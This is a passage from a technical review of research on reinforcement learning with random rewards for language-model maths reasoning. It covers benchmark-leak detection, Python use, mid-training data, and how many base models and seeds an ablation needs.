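| Max-K% | Probability of the most likely fifth of the tokens | 77.9 | 51.0 |
| Partial prompt | Overlap with the rest of the question | 55.9 | 55.1 |

Some individual benchmarks showed larger falls, with Max-K% dropping from 91.5% to 52.5% on the 2023 AMC questions. Min-K% kept some detection power, but on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it also fell close to chance when Wang and colleagues continued GRPO for 156 steps.

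The leak still raised benchmark scores after the evidence of it had faded. After the same GRPO run on clean questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 45.6% if it had trained on the leaked questions and 40.5% if it had not. A low detector score after reinforcement learning therefore doesn't mean the benchmark score is reliable.

Wang and colleagues traced the loss of evidence to clipping. Most of these detectors depend on a gap between how surprising the model finds its right answers to unseen questions and to leaked ones:

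$$
\text{gap}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{unseen}}[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{leaked}}[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)]
$$

They average the log-probability over the tokens of each answer. Their analysis suggests that the clip limits how much the model learns from unusual correct answers, which are more common on unseen questions. The model then settles on its typical answers on those questions too, and the gap shrinks. In an ablation on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO with the clip lowered the AUROC of a detector based on this gap from 75.5% to 61.3%, but only to 73.3% without it.

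The partial-prompt test was close to chance even before GRPO because the leak was introduced through supervised fine-tuning. This trained the model to produce the solution when given the question, but not to write the question itself. In pretraining, a model also learns to predict the text of the questions. The test is therefore suited to leaks in pretraining and can easily miss leaks introduced in later stages.

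### Asking for the answer without the reasoning

The partial-prompt test also fails when the training data contained a reworded version of the benchmark. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, propose a test that doesn't depend on exact wording:

1. Write a second version of each question with a new setting and different numbers, but the same method and difficulty.
2. Make the model answer at once. With an open model, this means starting its response with the words that introduce the final answer.
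3. Compare its accuracy on the two versions, or the probability that it gives to the right answers.

In one original question, six books form a stack 12 inches thick with 80 pages to the inch, so each book averages 160 pages. The new version has five notebooks in a stack 15 inches thick with 90 pages to the inch, so each notebook averages 270. A model that can do this arithmetic without writing out the steps should do about equally well on both. If it does clearly better on the original, it has probably memorized the answer to that question.

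The comparison must include a test in which the model answers without reasoning. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct could reason in full, it scored 95.8% on GSM8K's original training questions, which Qwen's developers say they used, and 96.2% on the new versions. Without reasoning, it did clearly better on the originals. A model can therefore have memorised answers without scoring any higher for it, although a score of 96% leaves little room for a difference.

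To summarise the evidence, Lan and colleagues turn the p-value $p$ of the comparison into a confidence score $C$. For $p$ below about 0.37,

$$
C=\frac{B}{B+1},\qquad B=\frac{1}{-e\,p\ln p}
$$

and otherwise $C$ is 0.5, which means no evidence of a leak. A p-value of 0.05 gives only 0.71, and 0.01 gives 0.89. The score is an upper bound on the probability of a leak, for someone who started out thinking a leak as likely as not.

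The OLMo models can be used to check a contamination test, because their developers disclosed that the training data included the MATH training questions. Lan and colleagues tested 700 of these questions.

| Model | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, new numbers (%) | Confidence from accuracy | Confidence from answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 14.3 | 10.0 | 0.88 | Over 0.998 |
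| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 22.1 | 17.0 | 0.99 | Over 0.998 |

The test detected the known exposure in both models, and token probabilities gave a clearer signal than accuracy. The experiment doesn't show how often the test would give false positives on OLMo, because it included no questions that the models had definitely not seen. Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-Math were checked on such questions using GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems newer than both models. Their confidence scores stayed close to 0.5.

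Qwen2.5-Math seems to have memorized MATH-500 less firmly than the MATH training questions, which its developers deliberately trained it on. Without reasoning, it scored 49.3% on the original training questions and 31.3% on new versions of them, compared with 34.0% and 32.4% for MATH-500. The model gave the correct answers a higher probability on the original MATH-500 questions (0.33) than on the new versions (0.26), which is strong evidence that it had been exposed to MATH-500. But this exposure rarely led it to produce a correct answer that it would otherwise have missed.

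### Whether the leak caused the gains

Together, the completed questions and the raised answer probabilities are strong evidence that Qwen2.5 models were trained on much of MATH-500 before anyone used it to test random rewards. A MATH-500 score is therefore a poor measure of how well these models handle unfamiliar problems. An ablation that relies on MATH-500 should also include newer questions, even if the leak turns out to have contributed little to the gains.

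It is still unclear why random rewards produce gains. Across some models, stronger recall goes with a larger gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the most questions and gained the most, while Llama-3.1-8B completed few and did not gain. But Qwen2.5-7B completed a fifth of the MATH-500 questions and a third of the AMC questions, and random rewards did not clearly help it, so a leak by itself is not enough to produce a gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also had far more training in mathematics than the other two models, which could explain both its recall and its gain. Haoze Wu et al. also report gains from random rewards on tasks where they found no sign of a leak.

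A more direct experiment would be to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, let it reason in full, and measure its gain on both the original MATH-500 questions and versions with new numbers. If the gain comes from memorised answers, it should largely disappear on the new versions. If it is the same size on both, the model has become better at using methods it already knew or at presenting its answers. With 500 questions of each kind and several training runs, the experiment could distinguish a 20-point gain from none while keeping the task, reward and base model the same.

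## Testing for prior skills and mid-training on reasoning traces

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so any lasting improvement must draw on what the model can already do. That ability could come from memorised answers, a useful reasoning habit, general competence at the task, or mid-training on reasoning traces. Habits are the easiest to study because they are visible in the model's answers. Testing the effect of mid-training properly requires training a base model again.

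### Writing Python without running it

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes Python in 65.0% of its answers to MATH-500, although it cannot run the code. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. In one example, when asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a short program, predicted that it would print 10.816653826391969, and gave the right answer, 3√13.

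| Base model | Answers with Python (%) | Accuracy with Python (%) | Accuracy without Python (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B, instruction-tuned | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 |

For the first model, the June 2025 paper gives 28.0 in its text and 35.0 in its table, but only 28.0 is consistent with the overall score of 49.4. The last figure for OLMo is based on only ten answers. The pretrained-only OLMo-2-7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and the two instruction-tuned Llama models never wrote Python.

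These figures are correlational, since a model might write Python mainly on questions it finds easy. Shao and colleagues also followed the same questions through training, which gives a closer comparison. After 150 steps of random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had switched from plain language to Python on 142 of the 500 questions, and its accuracy on those questions had risen from 23.9% to 69.0%. Those 142 questions account for 64 of the 78 extra correct answers. On the 268 questions it answered with Python both before and after training, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.2% to 57.8%.

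With correct rewards, by contrast, 62 of the 144 extra correct answers, the largest share, came from questions that the model answered in plain language both before and after training. Another 36 came from questions where the model switched to Python. Python use rose early in the run and then fell to 47% by step 150, so correct rewards must have improved more than the choice of method.

On average across the rewards that changed the model's method, switching to Python produced 58.3% of the gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 78.7% on the 1.5B version. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, 93.9% of the gain came from switching away from Python. Training can therefore improve two related models by making one use Python more and the other use it less.

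Shao and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was pretrained on many solutions containing code. The model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark questions, but it stopped using Python when they rewrote the questions as different stories.

### Forcing and forbidding Python

Following the questions through training doesn't prove that the switch to Python caused the gain, because the models also changed in other ways, such as repeating themselves less. To test whether the switch was the cause, Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

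| Base model | Change on MATH-500 (points) | Score with normal start (%) | Score with Python start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +24.2 | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +15.0 | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +10.0 | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −1.2 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B, instruction-tuned | −2.8 | 21.4 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.4 | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −21.6 | 36.8 | 15.2 |
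| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −28.6 | 36.8 | 8.2 |

This is causal evidence that the same opening sentence helps some base models and harms others. It is weaker evidence that Python helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because placeholder text in the prompt raised that model's score more, by 19.4 points. Qwen2.5-1.5B also gained 10 points, although it never wrote Python unprompted. An opening sentence of similar length that doesn't mention Python would be a useful control.

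Shao and colleagues also trained models with a reward for any answer containing the word "python". Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used Python in more than 99% of its answers. Both Qwen2.5-Math models improved at least as much as they had with the prompt, while the other models improved little.

The opposite test rewarded an answer only if it met the usual condition and contained no Python. With this restriction, the format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The incorrect reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500 and smaller gains on the AMC and AIME. Of these two spurious rewards, Python therefore seems essential only to the effect of the format reward.

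Format and incorrect rewards lowered the score of the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B. When Shao and colleagues added the ban on Python, the same rewards raised it by 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively. A reward that carries no reliable information about correctness can therefore help OLMo too, if it discourages a habit that hurts the model's performance.

Code reasoning can't explain every gain from random rewards. Haoze Wu et al. report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score by 16.7 points while its use of Python rose from 89.1% to 94.2%. This model is less accurate when it uses Python, so using Python more often should have lowered its score.

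### Sorting tasks by what the model can already do

Haoze Wu et al. propose a more general explanation based on "model-task alignment", which is how well the base model can already do a task, measured by pass@k before training. The term is unrelated to alignment with human values. They argue that spurious rewards, training on one example and similar shortcuts work only when model-task alignment is high.

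One study tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic puzzles. To separate competence from leakage, it sorted the model-task pairs by pass@k and by whether the model could complete the benchmark's questions from their openings.

| Pass@k before training | Sign of a leak | Pairs of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Qwen on mathematics |
| High | No | Both models on KOR-Bench's Operation and Counterfactual puzzles |
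| Low | No | Llama on mathematics; both models on SynLogic, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), its harder successor, and KOR-Bench's Logic, Cipher and Puzzle categories |

The middle row matters most because leakage and competence would produce different results there. Neither model exactly completed any Operation or Counterfactual question, even when given the first 80% of its text.

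The next table shows how much scores changed after 300 training steps. For the logic tests, the models trained on SynLogic puzzles, so the KOR-Bench and BIG-Bench Hard results show whether the training transferred to other tasks.

| Test | Qwen, random rewards | Qwen, correct rewards | Llama, random rewards | Llama, correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | +16.7 | +30.2 | −5.7 | +6.1 |
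| Operation | +26.4 | +55.2 | +8.8 | +15.6 |
| Counterfactual | +13.6 | +62.4 | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| SynLogic | +8.7 | +41.1 | −0.8 | +20.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −12.5 | +17.5 | −6.5 | +10.5 |
| Logic | −1.2 | +38.4 | −5.2 | +5.6 |
| Cipher | −1.2 | +15.6 | −4.0 | +3.2 |
| Puzzle | +0.4 | +16.0 | −1.2 | +13.6 |

Random rewards mostly helped where pass@k was high. The main exception is SynLogic, where Qwen rose from 1.5% to 10.2%. Llama's Counterfactual result is weak evidence either way, because the model started at 86.4% and even correct rewards added only 2.4 points.

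The Operation category has 250 questions. At that sample size, Qwen's gain from random rewards is more than six standard errors, but Llama's is only about two, before allowing for variation between training runs. Llama doesn't use Python on these puzzles, so if its gain is real, it has a different source from Qwen2.5-Math's.

The MATH-500 row also shows that the conclusion depends on which difference a researcher reports. Random rewards raised Qwen's score and lowered Llama's. But correct rewards beat random ones by 13.5 points on Qwen and 11.8 on Llama, and the gap between those two margins is well within sampling error. Correct scoring therefore helped both models about equally, and they differed in how the rest of the training affected them.

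### One training example, and a doubtful baseline

Haoze Wu et al. also trained the models on only one or two problems for 300 steps. On MATH-500, this raised Qwen from 40.8% to between 58.7% and 65.2%, compared with 71.0% after training on the full dataset. Llama started at 32.5% and finished between 30.3% and 33.1%. Both models improved on Operation puzzles, but neither scored above 2.4% on SynLogic. Choosing the problems with a published selection algorithm gave no better results overall than choosing them at random.

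They then tried two puzzles that the models could sometimes solve. One was to sort words by an altered alphabet, and the other was to find errors in a worked solution to a bracket-matching problem. Training on either one quickly raised the models' success rate on that puzzle and others of its type, but not on other types.

One of these runs casts doubt on the Operation results. The selection algorithm chose a puzzle so hard for Qwen that the reward stayed at zero throughout training. With no training signal, the entropy and length of the answers hardly changed, and the model should have been almost the same after 300 steps as before. Yet its listed Operation score is 69.2%, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model.

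A 42-point gain from a run with no training signal suggests a measurement fault. The starting score may have been measured with a prompt that didn't suit the untrained model. If that model's true score is near 69%, the 53.6% it reached with random rewards was a drop. Llama scored 69.2% both after training on this puzzle and after training with random rewards, so its gain may not come from the rewards either. Scoring the untrained models again in the same set-up would resolve this. Until then, the Operation result is weak evidence that random rewards work without a leak.

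Test-time reinforcement learning, which uses the model's most common answer as the label, gave a similar pattern after 30 steps.

| Model and test | Accuracy of the most common answer before training (%) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 54.2 | +21.3 |
| Qwen, Operation | 46.0 | +28.4 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 2.2 | +0.3 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 46.3 | +8.7 |
| Llama, Operation | 73.6 | +23.2 |
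| Llama, SynLogic | 1.5 | 0.0 |

The reason here is that the most common answer is right only 2% of the time, so nearly all the labels are wrong. The gains on Operation are also more credible because Haoze Wu et al. tracked the accuracy of the most common answer during training, and on Llama it rose from 73.6% to 88.4%. But Llama's gain on MATH-500 doesn't fit their classification, which lists that pair as low.

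### Whether pass@k explains the pattern

When rewards depend on the answers, training on one example can't begin until the model gets that example right at least once in a group of samples. The chance of this is pass@k, with $k$ equal to the group size. The same reasoning helps explain why negative-only training failed on hard puzzles.

Random rewards differ within nearly every group whatever the model writes, so this variation doesn't depend on a high pass@k. A high pass@k shows only that correct answers are within the model's reach. The claim that random rewards bring out answers within reach comes close to restating the observation, because it doesn't explain why training should favour the correct ones. GRPO's clipping might favour them by strengthening behaviour that is already likely, but its effect on accuracy is still disputed.

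Haoze Wu et al. also give no numerical cut-off for high or low pass@k. They class Qwen as high on Operation and Counterfactual, where its starting scores are 27.2% and 17.2%, but low on BIG-Bench Hard, where it starts at 45.2%. This could be consistent if pass@k rises much faster with $k$ on the first two tests. A stricter test would fix $k$ and the cut-off in advance, then predict the results for new pairs of model and task. The design also has no pair with leaked questions and low pass@k, so it can't isolate the effect of a leak.

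Testing on generated problems avoids the question of leakage, but the results conflict. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) tested random rewards on generated arithmetic with one to three operations on numbers of two to six digits. The rewards brought no improvement and often lowered accuracy, as in Mingqi Wu et al.'s experiment with longer calculations. By contrast, *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports large gains on generated word problems for at least some base models.

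### The same model at different stages of training

*Probe with Participation Trophies* runs reinforcement learning from checkpoints saved during OLMo-2-7B's pretraining and mid-training. The model's size and architecture stay the same, and the test uses newly generated grade-school word problems.

After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, correct and random rewards each added about half a point. At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points to a starting accuracy of 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3. Only 5 billion tokens into mid-training, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a starting score of 13.5%.

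Four of the eight runs in that last average reached between 59.0% and 77.5% and produced most of the gain. Over 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. Mid-training made large gains possible but not reliable, so a team that tested one checkpoint with one seed could have concluded either that random rewards help or that they don't.

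Part of the difference could come from the later checkpoint writing better answers. To rule this out, the experimenters stored answers with random rewards and ran 16 pairs of training runs, with both checkpoints in a pair trained on the same set. On answers from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained 0.6 points and the later one 4.5. On answers from the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. Since both models trained on the same answers and rewards, the difference between their gains must come from the models themselves.

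Accuracy before training doesn't fully capture this property. Two OLMo checkpoints each scored 3.5%, but their best runs under correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%. Their pass@k may have differed, and measuring it would have been a good test of Haoze Wu et al.'s account.

The most surprising experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. A checkpoint from 50 billion tokens into mid-training started at 20.5%. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 random-reward runs reached 68.5%. When the instruction was also removed, no evaluation went above 23%. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

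A string of random tokens contains no arithmetic to practise or benchmark questions to remember. The paper acknowledges that the model may have learned a more reliable way of producing answers. Large gains from random rewards therefore don't require a benchmark leak, although a leak could still contribute to Qwen's gains on MATH-500.

How early in pretraining a model begins to benefit from reinforcement learning also depends on the task. Training OLMo 2's 462-billion-token checkpoint with correct rewards brought it to 97.5% on looking up invented facts but only 8.5% on the word problems. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning works early in pretraining on GSM8K, where its checkpoints could already solve some of the problems.

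### Changing Llama's mid-training

Comparing checkpoints shows that mid-training matters, but not which data makes the difference. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, varied the mid-training data. They first trained the pretrained-only Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with the same GRPO settings and correct rewards. Qwen improved substantially, while Llama gained little and got worse on GSM8K, because it tended to write a boxed answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit.

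They then continued training Llama on 20 billion tokens of different mixes, and ran reinforcement learning on each resulting model.

| Mid-training data | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Maths web pages from FineMath-4plus | Marginal gains, with the same endless repetition |
| Maths web pages from MegaMath-Web-Pro | Significant gains |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro with 10% short worked solutions | No further gain |
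| MegaMath-Web-Pro with 10% long reasoning traces | Significant further gains, but sudden collapses |
| Either of the last two mixes with 1% instruction data | Better results later in training, but still a decline with long traces |

All these models came from the same Llama model, so this is causal evidence that mid-training data changes how a model responds to reinforcement learning. The quality of the web pages had a large effect, even before the team added worked solutions.

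The effect of long reasoning traces is less certain. Models trained on them could write up to 8,192 tokens during reinforcement learning, while the others were limited to 4,096, so some of the benefit may come from the higher limit. To prevent the collapses, Wang and colleagues changed the prompt and raised the limit in stages, from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 and then 8,192. Someone who kept the original settings might have concluded that long traces make a model unsuitable for reinforcement learning.

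In another experiment, they compared 20, 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training. The models trained on 70 and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token model scored higher afterwards. As with the OLMo checkpoints, the starting scores did not reflect a difference that affected later training.

The final recipe used 200 billion tokens, mostly maths web pages, followed by 20 billion in three branches. The branches shared 70% of their data. The other 30% was long reasoning traces in one branch, short worked solutions in another, and a mixture of the two in the third.

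| 3B model | MATH-500 before reinforcement learning (%) | GSM8K before reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.2-3B | 7.4 | 30.5 |
| After 200 billion tokens | 22.4 | 56.0 |
| Long-trace branch | 25.8 | 56.1 |
| Mixed branch | 30.8 | 64.4 |
| Short-solution branch | 31.4 | 63.3 |

The long-trace branch started with the lowest scores of the three, but after reinforcement learning it matched Qwen2.5-3B and did slightly better than the other two branches. At 1B, it was slightly behind them. The advantage of long traces may depend on model size, though such small differences between training curves could also be due to chance.

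Part of the improvement may come from practice on similar questions. Wang and colleagues found that worked solutions based on datasets such as GSM8K and MATH helped more than solutions from general web pages, and they concluded that it matters how closely the training data match the final task. Their experiments show that mid-training can close the gap between Llama and Qwen, but they can't establish whether it created the gap because Qwen's developers have not published their data.

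Wang and colleagues used only correct rewards, so their experiments don't show whether mid-training would make Llama respond to random ones. The Llama model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning traces did respond to random rewards, but no one has reported testing them on the OctoThinker branches.

### The random-reward check on Olmo 3

Olmo 3 has a different advantage, since its pretraining and mid-training data are public. In a set of runs called RL-Zero, Ettinger and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the base model without supervised or preference training first. They used these runs partly to compare mid-training mixes that contained reasoning data. They also tried random rewards, which brought no gains, and took this as evidence that the benchmarks had not leaked into the training data.

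That inference assumes that a leak produces a gain, but it didn't clearly produce one for Qwen2.5-7B in Shao and colleagues' runs. Gains can also appear without a leak. *Probe with Participation Trophies* found large gains from random rewards late in the mid-training of OLMo-3-7B, on problems generated for the study. Searching Olmo 3's published data for the benchmark questions is a more direct test for a leak.

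Ettinger and colleagues also tested reasoning traces at a later stage, by fine-tuning an early version of the 7B Instruct model with and without a previous round of fine-tuning on traces. The extra round raised the model's average score from 44.5 to 47.8 and its MATH score from 60.3 to 65.9, but left its BIG-Bench Hard score almost unchanged. The extra round also increased the total amount of training, so the content of the traces may not be the only cause.

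### Models pretrained from scratch

The most controlled evidence comes from small models whose entire training history the researchers chose. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and varying amounts of three sets of worked problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions in code, while OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. Each set has a recognisable format, so the researchers could tell which set a model's answers followed.

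During reinforcement learning on GSM8K, the models quickly settled on a single format. For the 150-million-parameter models, this was usually TinyGSM's simple code. A 1-billion-parameter model with the same pretraining data shifted to ordinary language, although this was its least common format at the start and TinyGSM's was more accurate. These shifts closely resemble the changes in Qwen's use of Python, but here the researchers know where each format came from.

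The preferred format was not always the best one. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but moved to TinyGSM's within one pass through the training questions. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model started with a similar split but moved to the OpenMathInstruct1 format and finished with lower accuracy. Counting how often the base model used each format before reinforcement learning would not have predicted this difference.

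They also raised the KL penalty coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01, which preserved some answers in other formats and prevented a decline in pass@64, while pass@1 ended about the same. The same ablation might have shown less effect on a model with only one format, because there would have been no other formats to preserve.

The pretraining mix also affected how well the gains transferred to harder questions. The table shows MATH-500 results for the 1-billion-parameter models after training on GSM8K. MMQA is another question-and-answer dataset.

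| Worked problems in pretraining | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8 | 9.6 | +4.8 |
| TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6 | 12.6 | +4.0 |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4 | 43.6 | +10.2 |
| OpenMathInstruct2 and MMQA | 34.6 | 44.4 | +9.8 |
| All three sets | 33.4 | 43.8 | +10.4 |

The three mixes with OpenMathInstruct2 gained about twice as many points as the other two. The difference between any two gains is within two standard errors, so the agreement among the three mixes is more convincing than any one comparison.

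In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained 100-million-parameter models on generated arithmetic problems, mostly with one kind of story. A second kind of story appeared only in problems with two operations, and its share of the pretraining data varied between models. All the models then went through the same reinforcement learning on both kinds of story, with up to 20 operations per problem.

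The models learned to solve the harder problems in the second kind of story, even those with 20 operations, when such stories made up 1% of pretraining, but not when they made up 0% or 0.1%. A training method could therefore seem to work on one base model and fail on another because of a difference in pretraining data too small for most developers to mention.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the problems. After pretraining on problems with two to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on problems in that range but not pass@128. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 too. With the total amount of computation fixed, combining mid-training with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

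*Select and Improve* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using arithmetic in a finite number system. When earlier training had shown a model several ways to solve a problem, reinforcement learning quickly taught it which to use. Reinforcement learning also taught models that had already seen two-part problems to solve ones with three to five parts, but it did not teach models to combine parts without such earlier examples.

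These experiments are strong causal evidence because the researchers changed the earlier data and kept the later training the same. Their weakness is that the models are much smaller than those in most ablations. The preferred format in *Echo Chamber* changed between 150 million and 1 billion parameters, so the details may change again at 7 billion.

### Testing whether a skill changes a term's effect

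Most of these experiments measure what a whole training run achieves, but someone running an ablation needs to know whether a skill or a kind of mid-training changes the effect of one term in the objective. The most direct test is to give one copy of a model the skill, leave another without it, and run the ablation on both.

The OctoThinker branches are a convenient starting point. The long-trace and short-solution branches share the same Llama model and the same first 200 billion tokens of mid-training. A team could train each with and without the term, using several seeds, and compare

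$$
D(\text{long-trace branch}) - D(\text{short-solution branch})
$$

If this difference is clearly above or below zero, the last 20 billion tokens of mid-training changed the term's effect. Neither model family nor size can explain it. The team should use the same length limit for all runs and check that correct rewards improve both branches.

A habit is easier to change. The team could fine-tune two copies of a base model on its own correct answers to the same questions, one on answers that use Python and the other on answers that don't, then repeat the ablation on each copy. The team can test the effect of competence without changing the model, by running the ablation on one base model with two sets of training and test questions, one with high pass@k and one with low. Both sets should contain the same kind of problem, such as arithmetic problems with different numbers of steps. If one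 set were mathematics and the other logic puzzles, the type of task could explain the result as easily as the model's competence.

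## How many base models a claim needs, and which

One base model is enough to show that something can happen, or to refute the claim that a term always helps, but a claim about models in general needs a sample of models.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The term can help | One model, with enough seeds and questions to rule out chance |
| The term doesn't always help | One model that could have improved in the set-up but clearly didn't benefit from the term |
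| The term helps on average | Several unrelated models, and a statement of which models the average covers |
| The term helps nearly every model | Dozens of unrelated models without a clear exception, or a well-tested explanation |
| The term helps models with a certain property | Models with and without the property that are otherwise as similar as possible |

A negative measured effect on one model may be noise, so it isn't enough to establish a counterexample. Suppose a term adds exactly 3 points to every model, and a team measures each effect with a standard error of 2.1 points. In a panel of ten models, the chance that at least one measured effect is negative is more than half. The team should rerun the ablation on that model with new seeds before concluding that the term harmed it.

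### More seeds or more models

Statisticians describe this situation with a random-effects model. The effect that a team measures on base model $m$ with training seed $j$ is

$$
D_{mj}=\mu+a_m+e_{mj}
$$

where $\mu$ is the average effect over all the models the claim covers. The term $a_m$ is the difference between that average and the true effect on model $m$, and its standard deviation $t$ measures the spread between models. The term $e_{mj}$ is the chance variation between training runs, with standard deviation $s$. If the team tests $M$ models with $S$ seeds each, the variance of its estimate of $\mu$ is

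$$
\frac{t^2}{M}+\frac{s^2}{MS}
$$

Extra seeds reduce only the second part. The table shows the standard error for ten measurements of the effect when $t$ is 10 points and $s$ is 3. Each measurement uses one run with the term and one without.

| Base models | Seeds for each | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.3 |

A spread of 10 points is large but plausible. Length normalisation in DPO had effects of +5.9 and −5.1 on the two Mistral models (see Repeating ablations of preference objectives), which gives a standard deviation of 7.8.

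A team that tests one model can't measure the larger source of error, which is variation between models. Its ten seeds agree closely, so it calculates a standard error of 0.9 points and treats an effect of 2 points as established. If the true average over all models is zero, the team will find a "significant" effect 85% of the time. With the same known value of $s$, the figure would be 57% with one seed and 95% with 100 seeds. Extra seeds make the estimate for that one model more precise, which makes a false conclusion about other models more likely.

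Psychologists have had the same problem in experiments on words, where the words correspond to base models and the participants to training seeds. If people read twenty particular nouns faster than twenty particular verbs, testing more people makes the result for those forty words more precise, but doesn't show that it holds for other nouns and verbs. Generalizing to other words anyway is what Clark, in 1973, called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that, in extreme cases, false positives were at least ten times as common as intended. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), the false positive rate can approach 100% as the number of participants grows.

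Yarkoni (2020), in *The generalizability crisis*, extends the criticism to tasks and research sites. He argues that psychologists routinely allow for differences between people but seldom for differences between the other things they mean to generalise over. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) makes the related point that an experiment in one setting estimates the effect in that setting (a simple effect), while varying the setting brings researchers closer to the main effect. An ablation on Qwen alone likewise estimates a simple effect, the effect on Qwen.

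The best number of seeds per model depends on the cost of adding a model, since each new one needs its own prompt checks and tuning. Let $K$ be that cost, measured in pairs of runs with and without the term. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

$$
S=\frac{s}{t}\sqrt{K}
$$

If tuning a model uses as much of the budget as three pairs of runs, $t$ is 10 and $s$ is 3, the formula gives about half a seed, so the team should run one seed and use the rest of the budget for more models. Even if tuning used as much as 100 pairs, the formula would give only three seeds. More seeds make sense when training is erratic, as it was in the random-reward runs without clipping.

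Two training seeds per model are a better minimum than one. With a single seed, a team can still estimate the average effect, but it can't separate real differences between models from training noise. The ten evaluation seeds that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend can't replace a second training run.

### The effect on the next model

Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, show why an average effect is a poor guide to the next case. They compare eight trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, whose results were compatible, with 80 invented trials whose results vary widely. The two sets have the same average effect and standard error, but a doctor could rely on the treatment only in the first set.

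They propose reporting a prediction interval, a range intended to contain the true effect in a new case. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* writes out the formula, which for a panel of base models is

$$
\hat\mu\pm c_{M-2}\sqrt{\hat t^{\,2}+\mathrm{SE}^2}
$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the estimated average effect, SE is its standard error and $\hat t$ is the estimated spread between models. The multiplier $c_{M-2}$ comes from Student's t distribution with $M-2$ degrees of freedom. It is 12.7 for three models, 3.2 for five and 2.3 for ten. The interval can't be computed for two models. The next table assumes two seeds per model, $s=3$ and an estimated spread of 10 points.

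| Base models | 95% interval for the average effect | 95% interval for the effect on a new model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±25 | ±148 |
| 5 | ±13 | ±35 |
| 10 | ±7 | ±24 |
| 20 | ±5 | ±22 |

An interval of ±148 points on a test scored out of 100 means that results from three models are almost useless for predicting the effect on the next one. The interval is so wide mainly because a few models give a very poor estimate of the spread. If the effects on five models have a standard deviation of 10, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 6 to 29. With three models, the range is about 5 to 63.

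The interval for the average keeps shrinking as more models are added, but the interval for a new model can't fall below about ±20 because the models really differ by that much. Narrowing it further requires finding the moderator that accounts for the differences.

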